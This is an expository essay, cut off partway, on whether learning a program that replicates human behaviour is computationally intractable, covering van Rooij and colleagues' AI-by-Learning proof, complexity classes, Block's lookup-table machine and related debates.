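# Is Fully Replicating Human Behaviour with an AI Model Intractable?

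## What it means to replicate behaviour, and what makes a problem intractable

To replicate human behaviour with an AI model is to build a program that responds to situations as people do, mistakes included. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, six cognitive scientists and computer scientists (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argued that this is impossible in practice and offered a mathematical proof. They accept that a human-like program is possible in principle, but claim that no feasible method, present or future, can find one by learning from data about what people do. The paper drew attention largely because AI companies were describing human-level AI as close or even inevitable at the time. Olivia Guest put the point more bluntly on the science news site ScienceBlog, saying there will never be enough computing power to use machine learning to create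 an AI that draws on old knowledge in conversation as people do. The paper's own forecast is about systems built "within the next few decades or so".

### Four meanings of replication

How hard the task is depends a good deal on what "replicating behaviour" means. Suppose a colleague asks "How are you?" on a Monday morning, and 70 per cent of the people in the office answer "fine", 20 per cent answer "tired" and 10 per cent complain about the train.

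On the most demanding reading, a program has to give the answer that one particular person, say Anna, will give this Monday. If her answers depend partly on chance, no program can always get them right. A program might instead match the probabilities of her answers, saying "fine" on 70 per cent of Mondays, "tired" on 20 per cent, and so on. Its target is then a distribution, which gives the probability of each pair of a situation and a behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues call this distribution D and let it describe either a single person or a finite group.

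A weaker requirement is that the program never give an answer that no human would give. A program that says "fine" every time meets this requirement but fails to match the probabilities. Lastly, a program may pass as human in a test of the kind Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge holds a written conversation and decides whether the other party is a person. Success depends on the judge and on the length of the conversation, since "fine" is a good answer once but would seem strange the tenth time in a row.

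All of this concerns human-like behaviour, which is different from human-level performance. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without playing like a human.

A proof that replicating human behaviour is intractable should address the easiest version of the task, because the result then covers harder versions too. If no feasible method yields a program that gives only possible human answers, then none yields a program that matches the probabilities of those answers, since a program that matched them exactly would never give an answer that nobody gives. Nor could any feasible method yield a perfect predictor of Anna, because her answers are human answers. But a proof that nobody can predict Anna would not rule out other human-like programs. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore ask only that the program produce possible human behaviour somewhat more often than random guessing would.

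Whether the proof rules out passing a test depends on how strict the test is. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that current systems look human in loose tests but deny that they do in rigorous ones, so their proof need not rule out fooling a casual judge. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) of the University of Toronto considers a far stricter test, in which nobody can tell the program's language from a person's in any context, not even experts who check its knowledge and reasoning. A program that passed this test could hardly keep producing behaviour that no human shows, so a successful proof would have to rule it out.

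### Computationalism

Van Rooij and colleagues can accept that a human-like program exists because they grant computationalism, the view that human cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. "Computation" here means any step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output, whatever carries it out. The input is a situation and the output is a behaviour, both written as strings of zeros and ones. If cognition is such a procedure, then at least one program generates human behaviour, the one that people run.

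Many different programs may produce the same behaviour. Bubble sort and insertion sort put the same list in order by different steps, and a computer, a brain or a row of people passing cards along could carry out either. A program could therefore behave as people do while working quite differently inside. But we can know that such a program exists without knowing how long it would take to run, or how long an engineer would take to find it. Those questions require some complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory computations need.

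### Polynomial and exponential growth

Complexity theorists measure how the number of steps a procedure takes grows with the length of its input, n. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its steps grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. In exponential growth, n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ, where each extra unit of input doubles the number of steps.

| | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
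|---|---|---|---|
| n² steps | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| n³ steps | 1,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2ⁿ steps | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion steps a second | about a microsecond | about 13 days | about 40 trillion years |

An algorithm that takes n³ steps and one that takes 2ⁿ steps are about equally fast at n = 10. At n = 100, on a computer that runs a billion steps per second, the first takes a thousandth of a second and the second takes thousands of times the age of the universe. Success on small examples is therefore poor evidence that a method will scale.

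Since the 1960s, when Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed the convention, computer scientists have called a problem tractable if some procedure solves it in polynomial time, and intractable otherwise. The convention is useful but rough. A procedure that takes n²⁰⁰ steps on an input of length n counts as tractable even though it needs about 10⁶⁰ steps at n = 2, while one that takes 2 to the power 0.00001n steps counts as intractable but takes only about a thousand steps on an input of length one million. In a theorem, "intractable" describes how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the input, so drawing conclusions about what engineers can or cannot do requires a further argument.

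### P, NP and reduction

In complexity theory, a "problem" is a family of questions, and each question is an instance of it. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed list of 300 names is easy to check because it contains only 44,850 pairs. Finding such a list is much harder. Even in a network of 1,000 people, the number of possible groups of 300 has more than 260 digits, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them all.

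Computer scientists compare the difficulty of problems by reduction. Reducing problem A to problem B means finding a fast way to use any solver for B to solve A. For example, finding 300 people in a social network who are all strangers to each other reduces to finding 300 who are all friends. Deleting every friendship and linking every pair who were not friends before turns groups of mutual strangers into groups of mutual friends, so anyone who can find friends quickly can also find strangers quickly. If A reduces to B and A is hard, then B must be hard too, since a fast solver for B would give a fast solver for A. Van Rooij and colleagues argue this way, with a problem already known to be hard as A and learning human-like behaviour as B.

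A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. A polynomial-time procedure for a single NP-hard problem would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, making P and NP the same class. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, in which case no NP-hard problem is tractable, but the question is still open as of December 2026. Fortnow, who shares this belief, does not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

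According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November 2026 of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It concerns calculations that use only additions, multiplications and constants. Theorists had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, but proving it does not settle that question. Any result that rests on NP-hardness, including the 2024 theorem, therefore still depends on an unproven assumption.

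In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which many researchers had assumed was true. The hypothesis says that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, takes exponential time. (The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses.) As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time has an exponent that grows a little more slowly than n. That is still far more than polynomial, so 3-SAT remains intractable. The algorithm also doesn't help with every NP-hard problem. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for a short route through a set of cities, still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. But NP-hardness alone is not enough to conclude that a problem grows as fast as the bottom rows of the table. It gives a reason to expect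 growth beyond every polynomial, and how far beyond depends on the problem.

Some procedures make random choices as they run and may give a wrong answer. Complexity theorists also count these as feasible if they run in polynomial time and their chance of error stays well below one half, because repetition can make that chance as small as one likes. If a procedure is right two times out of three, running it 101 times and taking the majority answer brings the chance of error below one in a thousand. A method that learns from randomly drawn examples is such a procedure, since an unlucky draw can mislead it. To show that learning is intractable, one must therefore rule out randomised procedures as well as ordinary ones, and assuming P ≠ NP is not quite enough for that. The usual assumption is that randomised polynomial-time procedures cannot solve all of NP either, which is somewhat stronger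 than P ≠ NP but also unproved and widely believed.

A problem that is hard in general can still have easy instances. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) points out that the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, becomes almost trivial when all the cities lie on a circle. Similarly, Fortnow remarks that P and NP could differ while neural networks work perfectly well on the problems people care about. The main dispute between van Rooij and colleagues and their critic Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is whether human behaviour has structure that makes it easier to replicate, as the circle makes the salesman's route easier to find.

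### Three obstacles to a human-like program

Arguments that AI cannot replicate human behaviour often conflate three different obstacles. The most radical is that no possible program replicates it. Turing showed in 1936 that some well-defined problems are uncomputable, meaning that no program solves them, however long it runs. If human behaviour were uncomputable, computationalism would be false and engineers would have no program to find. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend roughly this position in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model we could generate can capture.

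A program that replicates human behaviour might also exist but take too long to run, in which case the behaviour would be computable but intractable. For example, a program that planned a person's day by comparing every possible order of errands would be correct, but too slow to be useful to a busy person.

The remaining possibility is that a fast program exists, but nobody can find it from data in feasible time. With a cipher, for example, someone who has the key can decode a message instantly, but someone who has only coded messages and their plain versions may need longer than a lifetime to find the key. The decoding program is short and fast, but it is hard to find among all the other programs of the same length. There are about 10³⁰ possible programs just 100 bits long. The search can be infeasible even when there are enough examples. By a standard result of learning theory, the number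 of examples needed to tell good programs of a given length from bad ones grows only in proportion to that length, while the work of searching can grow much faster.

The 2024 argument is of this last kind, since it concludes that human-like behaviour is intractable to learn. Guerzhoy rejects the proof but classifies it the same way, and he finds that a surprising number of other sceptical arguments about language models are also about learnability when stated precisely.

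### The tractable cognition thesis

There is good reason to focus on the difficulty of learning a model of human behaviour rather than of running one. People have finite brains and finite time, and they answer questions within seconds, so it seems that whatever procedure underlies human cognition must be feasible to run. Van de Pol and colleagues call this the tractable cognition thesis and credit it to Marcello Frixione (2001) and to van Rooij's own earlier work (2008). In its simplest formal version, the P-cognition thesis, human cognitive capacities are limited to those that a procedure can realise in polynomial time. This condition is necessary for a theory of the mind but not sufficient, since many fast procedures have nothing to do with how people think.

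The formal version may be too strict. Psychologists' models of vision, planning, language and decision-making are often NP-hard, and rejecting them all would be rash. Such a model may be broadly right but too general, covering situations that people cannot handle. Van Rooij therefore proposed a looser version in 2008, which also allows capacities that are hard in general, as long as the difficulty comes from some feature of the input that stays small in real life. The travelling salesman problem is similarly easy when only a few cities lie inside the circle.

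Computationalism implies that a program for human behaviour exists, and the tractable cognition thesis adds that this program is fast, at least on the inputs that people actually meet. Someone who accepts both cannot object that a human-like program would be impossible or too slow, because every human being is a counterexample. The engineer still has to find that program. Van Rooij and colleagues focus on this problem by assuming that every candidate program runs in polynomial time, so any hardness they derive cannot come from slow programs.

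## Why a lookup table makes replication possible in principle

A program could replicate human behaviour of limited length even if computationalism were false. It could store every situation a person might face, along with what that person would do in it, and look up the response. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He wanted to refute a definition that counts a system as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types to it, so he needed a system that could do this but plainly had no intelligence.

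### Block's machine

People can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible typed conversations lasting at most an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every such conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers give the machine a definite personality, such as that of Block's Aunt Bertha.

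A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine searches again for conversations that begin with A, B and C. This continues until the hour is up. In a smaller version, the programmers store a tree with a single reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. Both versions always have a sensible reply. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply, including the jokes, before the conversation began.

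Even someone who disagrees with Block about intelligence can accept that the machine replicates behaviour, because replication concerns only what the machine does. A machine that replies sensibly may still not reply like a human, and Block concedes that he has not shown that his machine could match a real person. But he adds that the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. If her replies depend partly on chance, the table can list the probability of each reply for every possible conversation so far, to any desired precision, and the machine can draw a reply at random with those probabilities.

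A lookup table could also produce behaviour other than typing. Block argues that rounding off sensory input doesn't change behaviour if the rounding is fine enough. He imagines Martians whose eyes send the brain a series of black-and-white dot pictures, like photographs in a newspaper. Only finitely many such pictures exist, and only finitely many sequences of them fit into a given time, so a table could control a robot that moves about and reacts to what it sees.

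A table that the programmers finished last year has no reply to a question about this morning's news. Block accepts a machine that imitates someone out of touch, like Robinson Crusoe. To copy a better-informed person, the programmers could count the news as part of the situation, but this would require many more entries. Block also admits that the machine works only up to a fixed length of conversation, but points out that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

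A program that replicates human behaviour of bounded length is possible in principle. Any function with finitely many inputs is computable, because a program can list each input with its output. The problems that Turing proved uncomputable all have infinitely many instances. A lookup table would work whether or not the mind is a computer. The correct table exists even if nobody knows its entries, in the same sense that a correct list of next year's lottery numbers exists.

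### The size of the table

Suppose the speakers use a vocabulary of 20,000 words. There are then 20,000ⁿ strings of n words, or about 10⁴³ for ten words and about 10⁴³⁰ for a hundred. Once n reaches 19, there are more strings than atoms in the observable universe, which contains roughly 10⁸⁰.

Most of these strings are gibberish, but the tree would still be enormous without them. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, compared with about 10⁸⁶ strings of that length. He then supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that only 10¹⁵ of those sentences make sense. Even then, the possible conversations outnumber the atoms in the observable universe after six sentences and reach 10¹⁵⁰⁰ after a hundred. The tree needs only one reply to each of the judge's fifty remarks, which reduces the number to 10⁷⁵⁰.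 That figure is still too low, because the machine also needs replies to any gibberish the judge types.

Block responds to such numbers by arguing that the machine need only be logically possible, because a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition of intelligence. An engineer, however, needs a program that fits into a computer. Block also thinks that physics may allow some version of the machine, such as one with fewer stored replies and a few conversational tricks, but he grants that such savings only postpone the explosion in size.

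### Short programs in place of tables

Memory and work can replace each other. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) gives the example of a child who multiplies 771 by 81. The child knows by heart that 7 times 8 is 56 and works out the rest. A child who had memorised all the products of three-digit numbers would have no work to do, but would need a vastly larger memory.

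*Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, gives the clearest case of a small program that can replace a lookup table too large to exist. In his "Summation Room", a person who cannot add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return the total with the help of a book. Book A is a lookup table, with a chapter for each possible first number, a section for each possible second number, and so on. It would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it cannot exist. A table with only 10²⁰ of those entries would be useless, since it would have a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a randomly chosen list.

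Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and instructions for using it. The person adds up the rightmost column digit by digit, writes down the last digit of the result, carries the rest to the next column and repeats this for all ten columns. Each of the 200 digits takes three lookups, so 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries give the same answers as Book A. Book C is an intermediate case. It relies on a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, which the person uses once for each number on the list. Levesque judged that much storage to be at the very limit of what anyone could build in 2009.

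The addition table shrinks because the same rule for carrying works in every column. Nearly all tables have no such pattern and can only be stored by writing them out. For example, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ tables that give a yes or a no for each of the 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one of these tables in 16 million has a program that short.

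We have reason to think the table of human behaviour can be compressed, because people produce that behaviour without the table. Block's argument doesn't settle whether it can, since the argument would work equally well for behaviour with no pattern. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses figures of about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses for the brain, which are tiny compared with 10⁷⁵⁰. If a program of comparable size can do what the brain does, then a compact replica exists. This step depends on computationalism, because the table argument alone gives us only a program too big for the universe.

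Block sketches a possible compact replica. A computer could store a description of all of a person's neurons and calculate, moment by moment, how they change and what the person's fingers will type. A lookup table needs more entries for a longer conversation, but this computer would keep solving the same equations, so if it could simulate someone for an hour, it might be able to simulate them for a year with the same equipment.

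### What the table's size has been taken to prove

Levesque was responding to the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined himself in a room, answering messages in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle claimed that he would not understand Chinese even if he memorised the book. Šekrst and Skansi endorse a reply by Ian Parberry, who objected that computation takes resources in every possible world, so a person with a table of that size could never answer in time. Levesque goes further and asks what a usable book would have to contain. He argues that anyone who gets the sums right without the impossible table must take the numbers apart, combine the pieces and put the results together, which is what adding is. Conversation in Chinese is more complicated than addition, so it should be at least as hard to produce without the real ability.

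The step from addition to Chinese is the weak one, and Levesque admits that "we can only wave our hands" about the Chinese book. Unlike a sum, which has one right answer, a remark has many acceptable replies, which leaves room for evasion and approximation. He grants that a program can pass for a fanatical baseball fan by only repeating "I love the Yankees!" He denies that such tricks would work in a long conversation on any subject, which is plausible, but the Summation Room does not establish it.

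In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) asks what a judge may conclude from a conversation that goes well. His first premise is that a machine that passes repeated tests of at least a minute almost certainly has a general capacity to reply sensibly without using storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. His second premise is that anything with such a capacity is intelligent.

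For the first premise, he borrows an idea from computer science called an interactive proof, in which random questions convince the questioner of a claim with a small, known chance of error. Suppose a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations. Its chance of passing three quarters of k randomly chosen conversations is then below e^(−k/16), which is about one in 500 for 100 conversations and one in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A good record on the sample is therefore strong evidence about untested conversations, and a machine that relied on memory would need entries for those too.

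Shieber then makes a crude estimate that the universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, or about 2⁶⁷⁰ bits. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are more possible conversations of 670 characters (about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk) than the universe could store. Even if the limit were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, conversations of 800 words would be too numerous to store. Block had speculated that infinitely divisible matter might let his tapes fit inside a human head, but Shieber cites a result from the physics of gravity that a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides.

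Block had already raised the objection to Shieber's second premise in 1981. The computer that simulates a person's neurons does not need exponentially large storage, but arguably it only works out what the person would say and does not itself think. According to Shieber, Block later said that this went too far. Shieber claims only to have answered the argument from the table, and leaves open that some other argument defeats the test. The objection does not matter for replication, since the computer would behave as the person does whether or not it thinks. Shieber's physical argument is useful for replication because it implies that any machine able to talk sensibly about any topic for a few minutes must contain something far more compact than a table.

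### From existence to search

Aaronson uses a lookup table to argue against the claim that no computer could ever pass for a person. People judge one another to be conscious after a short exchange, which he generously caps at 10²⁰ bits. A table of all exchanges up to that length is finite, so a program that passes exists, and no theorem about uncomputable problems can show otherwise. Anyone who still thinks machines must fail has to argue that we lack the resources to run such a program or to write it. They could conjecture, for example, that no program can pass using substantially fewer resources than the table. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this conjecture and little hope of proving it, since nobody can even prove P ≠ NP.

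One difficulty is that human conversations have a maximum length. For a fixed maximum, the table has a fixed size, so there is no growth to call exponential. Aaronson acknowledges this but wants to know how fast the required resources grow as the test gets longer, insofar as it makes sense to lengthen it. That is a fair question, but the growth rate by itself would not determine the resources needed for an hour's conversation.

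The physicist Roger Penrose, who believes that human mathematicians can do things no computer can, responded to the table by asking how anyone would pick out the correct list from all the lists of falsehoods. Aaronson finds this unsatisfying because Penrose had promised a task that computers fail, but his objection depends on what happens inside the machine. It is still a good engineering question. The mathematician Gil Kalai put a sharper version to Aaronson, suggesting that perhaps an efficient program for passing the test exists, but finding it would take exponential resources.

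Van Rooij and colleagues defend such a claim about programs that engineers try to learn from samples of human behaviour. They open their argument with a remark by the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread."

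## The learning problem that van Rooij and colleagues define

To turn Fodor's remark into a theorem, van Rooij and colleagues had to define exactly what an engineer who applies machine learning to human data is trying to do. They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can freely collect examples of what people do in different situations and feed them to any machine learning method, including methods not yet invented. The method turns the examples into a program, which should respond to a situation roughly as a person would.

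Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. Informally, the engineer can sample from the distribution D and must find an algorithm that behaves approximately like D. Most of the formal definition specifies what "approximately" means.

### Situations, behaviours and programs

A situation, s, is a string of n bits (zeros and ones), where n measures how much detail the description can hold. For example, a page of 2,000 characters at eight bits per character has an n of 16,000. A behaviour, b, is a string of m bits, where m is fixed. There are therefore 2ⁿ possible situations and 2ᵐ possible behaviours, and B is the set of all possible behaviours.

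B_s is the set of behaviours that people may show in situation s. Someone who is asked "What time is it?" may give the time, apologise for not having a watch or walk on, but is unlikely to recite the periodic table. B_s always leaves out at least one member of B, because otherwise any response would count as human-like. Van Rooij and colleagues simplify by fixing |B_s|, the number of behaviours in B_s. Their formula only makes sense if this number is the same in every situation, although in real life some questions permit far more answers than others.

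Dr. Ingenia sees only pairs (s, b) drawn from D, where s is a situation and b is something a person did in it, and never sees B_s itself. D determines both how often each situation comes up and how people respond to it. Drawing an example takes at least one step of computation, so a polynomial-time method can use only a polynomial number of examples.

Van Rooij and colleagues intend D to cover human behaviour in general. Their example is a person who plays chess, works out why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later draws on the incident when writing a novel. Van Rooij and Guest later clarified in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* that the theorem rules out predicting people across all domains, but that AI systems may still mimic them on well-circumscribed tasks. The formal definition does not include this restriction, so a distribution over chess positions and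 moves fits it just as well as one over all of human life.

The program comes from a class of algorithms, 𝒜, that the engineer considers suitable, such as neural networks. Dr. Ingenia writes each algorithm A as a program, L_A, in a description language for that class. The language must at least be able to express simple neural networks, logical circuits or something equivalent. Van Rooij and colleagues think it would be justified to require that the language can express every computable procedure, because people can in principle carry out any computation with pen and paper. They use the weaker requirement, which lets the theorem cover more kinds of program.

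Finally, the program may be at most K bits long, where K represents the memory Dr. Ingenia has available. For any realistic K, this limit rules out Block's lookup table.

### The condition for success

Given K and a way of sampling from D, Dr. Ingenia must find a program of at most K bits that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the program's score, which is the probability that its response to a situation drawn from D is one that people may show, so common situations count for more than rare ones. On the right side, |B_s|/|B| is the score a program would get by picking a behaviour from B at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat that score.

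Dr. Ingenia's search for the program must succeed with probability at least δ(n). It need not succeed every time, because an unlucky sample can mislead any learning method. If δ(n) is one in ten, nine out of ten attempts may produce useless programs.

Both δ(n) and ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but they must stay non-negligible. A function f is non-negligible if, for some fixed number d, f(n) ≥ 1/n^d for all sufficiently large n. The function 1/n² qualifies, with d = 2, and so do a constant margin of one per cent and even 1/n¹⁰⁰. The function 1/2ⁿ does not qualify, because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, overtaking n¹⁰⁰ for good just before n reaches 1,000.

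The line is drawn here because a feasible procedure can detect a non-negligible advantage. It can take about 1/ε² test cases to distinguish a program that beats chance by ε from one that guesses. At n = 100, that is a hundred million tests if ε is 1/n², but about 10⁶⁰ if ε is 1/2ⁿ. Similarly, an engineer whose attempts succeed with probability δ needs about 1/δ attempts to get one good program, which is feasible only if δ is non-negligible.

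### A toy case

Suppose three bits describe a situation in which you meet somebody in the street. The first bit encodes whether the other person is a stranger (0) or an acquaintance (1), the second whether they stay silent (0) or greet you (1), and the third whether you have time (0) or are in a hurry (1). Two more bits encode four possible behaviours: walk on, nod, say hello, or stop to chat. In each situation, people do exactly one of these.

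| Situation | Meaning | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | silent stranger, time | walk on |
| 001 | silent stranger, hurry | walk on |
| 010 | stranger greets, time | say hello |
| 011 | stranger greets, hurry | nod |
| 100 | silent acquaintance, time | say hello |
| 101 | silent acquaintance, hurry | nod |
| 110 | acquaintance greets, time | stop to chat |
| 111 | acquaintance greets, hurry | say hello |

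B_s has one member and B has four, so chance is 25 per cent. If all eight situations are equally common, a blind guesser gets two right on average. If the margin is 1/n², the program needs a score of at least 1/4 + 1/9, or about 36 per cent, which means getting at least three of the eight situations right. If δ(n) is also 1/n², Dr. Ingenia has to find such a program in at least one attempt out of nine. The definition only constrains large n, so these figures for n = 3 are an illustration.

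A program that always says hello, whatever the situation, gets three out of eight, or 37.5 per cent, and passes. A program that always nods gets two and fails.

The same trick seems to work for real behaviour. Suppose behaviours are 100-bit strings, of which there are about 10³⁰, and a million of them are acceptable in each situation. A random guess then has about a one in 10²⁴ chance of being acceptable. If a person might say nothing in one situation out of a hundred, a program that never says anything scores one per cent, which beats chance by a non-negligible margin. Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar low on purpose, but they also write that existing AI systems fail to meet it, which is hard to believe if a program that is always silent can meet it. AI-by-Learning can be hard only because of distributions in which no fixed response does well, and critics of the theorem dispute whether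 those distributions have anything to do with people.

### Why ideal conditions are supposed to give a lower bound

Dr. Ingenia's data contain no errors or irrelevant details, and each pair records exactly which situation led to which behaviour. Real engineers mostly train on text from the internet, which has lost much of its context, so they often do not know who wrote a sentence or what prompted it. Dr. Ingenia also does not have to solve the difficult problem of dividing a stream of behaviour into separate acts, because the pairs are already divided.

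Dr. Ingenia can also use any method, including deep learning, one not yet invented or one that isn't machine learning, but it must run in polynomial time to count as tractable. Computationalism guarantees that a suitable program exists, as long as K is large enough for the program to fit.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of AI-by-Learning is a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI from human data. If the task is intractable with perfect data and a very low bar, noisy data and a higher bar can only make it harder. The inference is sound as far as these concessions go, but it fails if the definition also leaves out something that real engineers have. Guerzhoy rejects the lower bound, arguing that van Rooij and colleagues have not ruled this out.

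### What the definition leaves out

The success condition does not depend on how often people choose each behaviour in B_s. When a colleague in the office asks "How are you?", 70 per cent of people say "fine" and 10 per cent complain about the train. A program that always says "fine", one that always complains about the train and one that reproduces the percentages exactly all count as fully successful. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, which runs from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, their distances from the human distribution are 0.3, 0.9 and 0 respectively. The formal task is therefore much easier than the informal one of behaving approximately like D.

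Ignoring frequencies also makes it unclear which behaviours belong to B_s. Among billions of people, somebody might respond to "How are you?" with almost anything, even by reciting the periodic table. If B_s includes every behaviour with a probability above zero, it may be so large that hardly any response counts as a mistake. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the members of B_s as "appropriate" in one place and as behaviours that people "may display" in another, and they give no threshold. The mathematics only requires B_s to be a definite set, but anyone testing a real system against the definition would have to choose a threshold.

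Conversation fits the definition only in part. Each test consists of one situation and one response. As in Block's machine, the situation could include everything the speakers have said so far, so a longer conversation would mean a larger n. But the test situations come from D, so people produced the earlier turns. In a real conversation, the program's own remarks become part of the situation, and one odd remark can lead to an exchange that no two people would have had, about which the examples contain little information. Errors also accumulate over a conversation. If errors are independent, a program with a 99 per cent chance of a human-like response at each turn has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred turns without one. Leaving out these difficulties also makes Dr. Ingenia's task easier, so it does not weaken the claim of a lower bound.

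The remaining omissions make the engineer's task harder. Dr. Ingenia can only wait for examples from D and cannot pick a situation and ask somebody what they would do in it. Psychologists routinely do this in experiments. Suppose Anna will buy a coffee at any price up to some limit between 1 and 1,000 cents. An experimenter who chooses the prices can halve the range with each question and find the exact limit in ten questions. An observer who sees her react to randomly chosen prices has to wait until both the highest price she would accept and the lowest she would refuse have come up, which takes about 1,500 observations on average.

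Asking questions can also save computation. Finite automata, for example, are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. A standard result in learning theory shows that a learner who can ask questions as well as draw random examples can learn any such machine in polynomial time, whereas learning them from random examples alone is as hard as breaking certain ciphers. But questions do not always help. Cryptographers design modern ciphers to withstand an attacker who can choose which messages to encrypt, and Dr. Ingenia could not learn a distribution built from such a cipher even if she could ask questions. AI-by-Learning might therefore remain intractable if the engineer could ask questions, but the current definition does not cover that case.

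Dr. Ingenia also lacks any prior knowledge of what D is like, which is probably the most important omission. In the street example, suppose the sample contains only the four situations in which people have time. There are 4⁴, or 256, ways to fill in the other four rows of the table, and all of them fit the data equally well. Across them, each behaviour is equally common in each missing row, so the engineer can only guess. But if the engineer knows that a hurry makes people one step less sociable, turning a chat into a hello, a hello into a nod and a nod into walking on, only the correct one of the 256 possibilities is left.

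Such knowledge can be built into a learning method as an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Guerzhoy points to the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no method is necessarily better than another on an arbitrary problem, although a good model exists for any particular computable function. Dr. Ingenia may use a method with any bias, but according to the paper's appendix, which Guerzhoy quotes, it has to succeed "regardless of the distribution D". A bias that suits one distribution will lead the method to the wrong patterns on another. Dr. Ingenia therefore cannot rely on the assumption that the data come from people, as a real engineer could.

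## The proof that the learning problem is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues prove by reduction that no fast method can meet this demand. They show that anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that complexity theorists already had strong reason to consider intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance "somewhat unnatural" and say it has no special connection to human cognition. It suits the proof because it has the form of a learning problem.

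### Perfect-vs-Chance

An instance of Perfect-vs-Chance consists of a whole number k and a way of drawing pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, its label. The solver knows in advance that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program M of at most k bits always predicts the label, so Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
- **Chance:** every program M of at most k bits, however slow, satisfies Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

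The task is to decide which. Here δ is any fixed number between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the success probability δ(n) in AI-by-Learning.

The term added to 1/2 is tiny. If δ is 1/2 and n is 10,000, it is about 10⁻³⁰. Guerzhoy's preprint gives the term as 1/2ⁿ, which is probably a misprint, because the text still describes δ as a constant even though the formula no longer contains it. The reduction would work with either version, since both terms are negligible, but the known hardness result is for the version with δ.

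It is easy to tell whether a single program predicts perfectly or only guesses, because a program that guesses gets twenty labels in a row right about once in a million attempts. But the chance case is a claim about every program of up to k bits, and there are far too many of those to test one by one. Finding a perfect program would settle the question, but trying a billion useless ones gives almost no evidence that a perfect one doesn't exist. Looking at the samples may not help either, because the labels can look like coin flips in both cases to anyone who doesn't know the rule behind them.

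### Hirahara's theorem

A fast algorithm for this problem might still exist, so none of this proves that the problem is hard. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara (2022) proved that a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The computer scientist Ker-I Ko had raised the underlying question about three decades earlier and shown that a large family of standard proof techniques could not resolve it.

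Hirahara starts from the problem of finding the smallest group of people that satisfies a rule. Suppose a company's safe opens only for a group that contains Ada or Ben, and Ben or Cleo, and Cleo or Dev. Ben and Cleo can open it together, but nobody can open it alone. The smallest group is easy to find among four people, but with many people and a complicated rule, finding it is NP-hard, and so is finding a group close to the smallest size.

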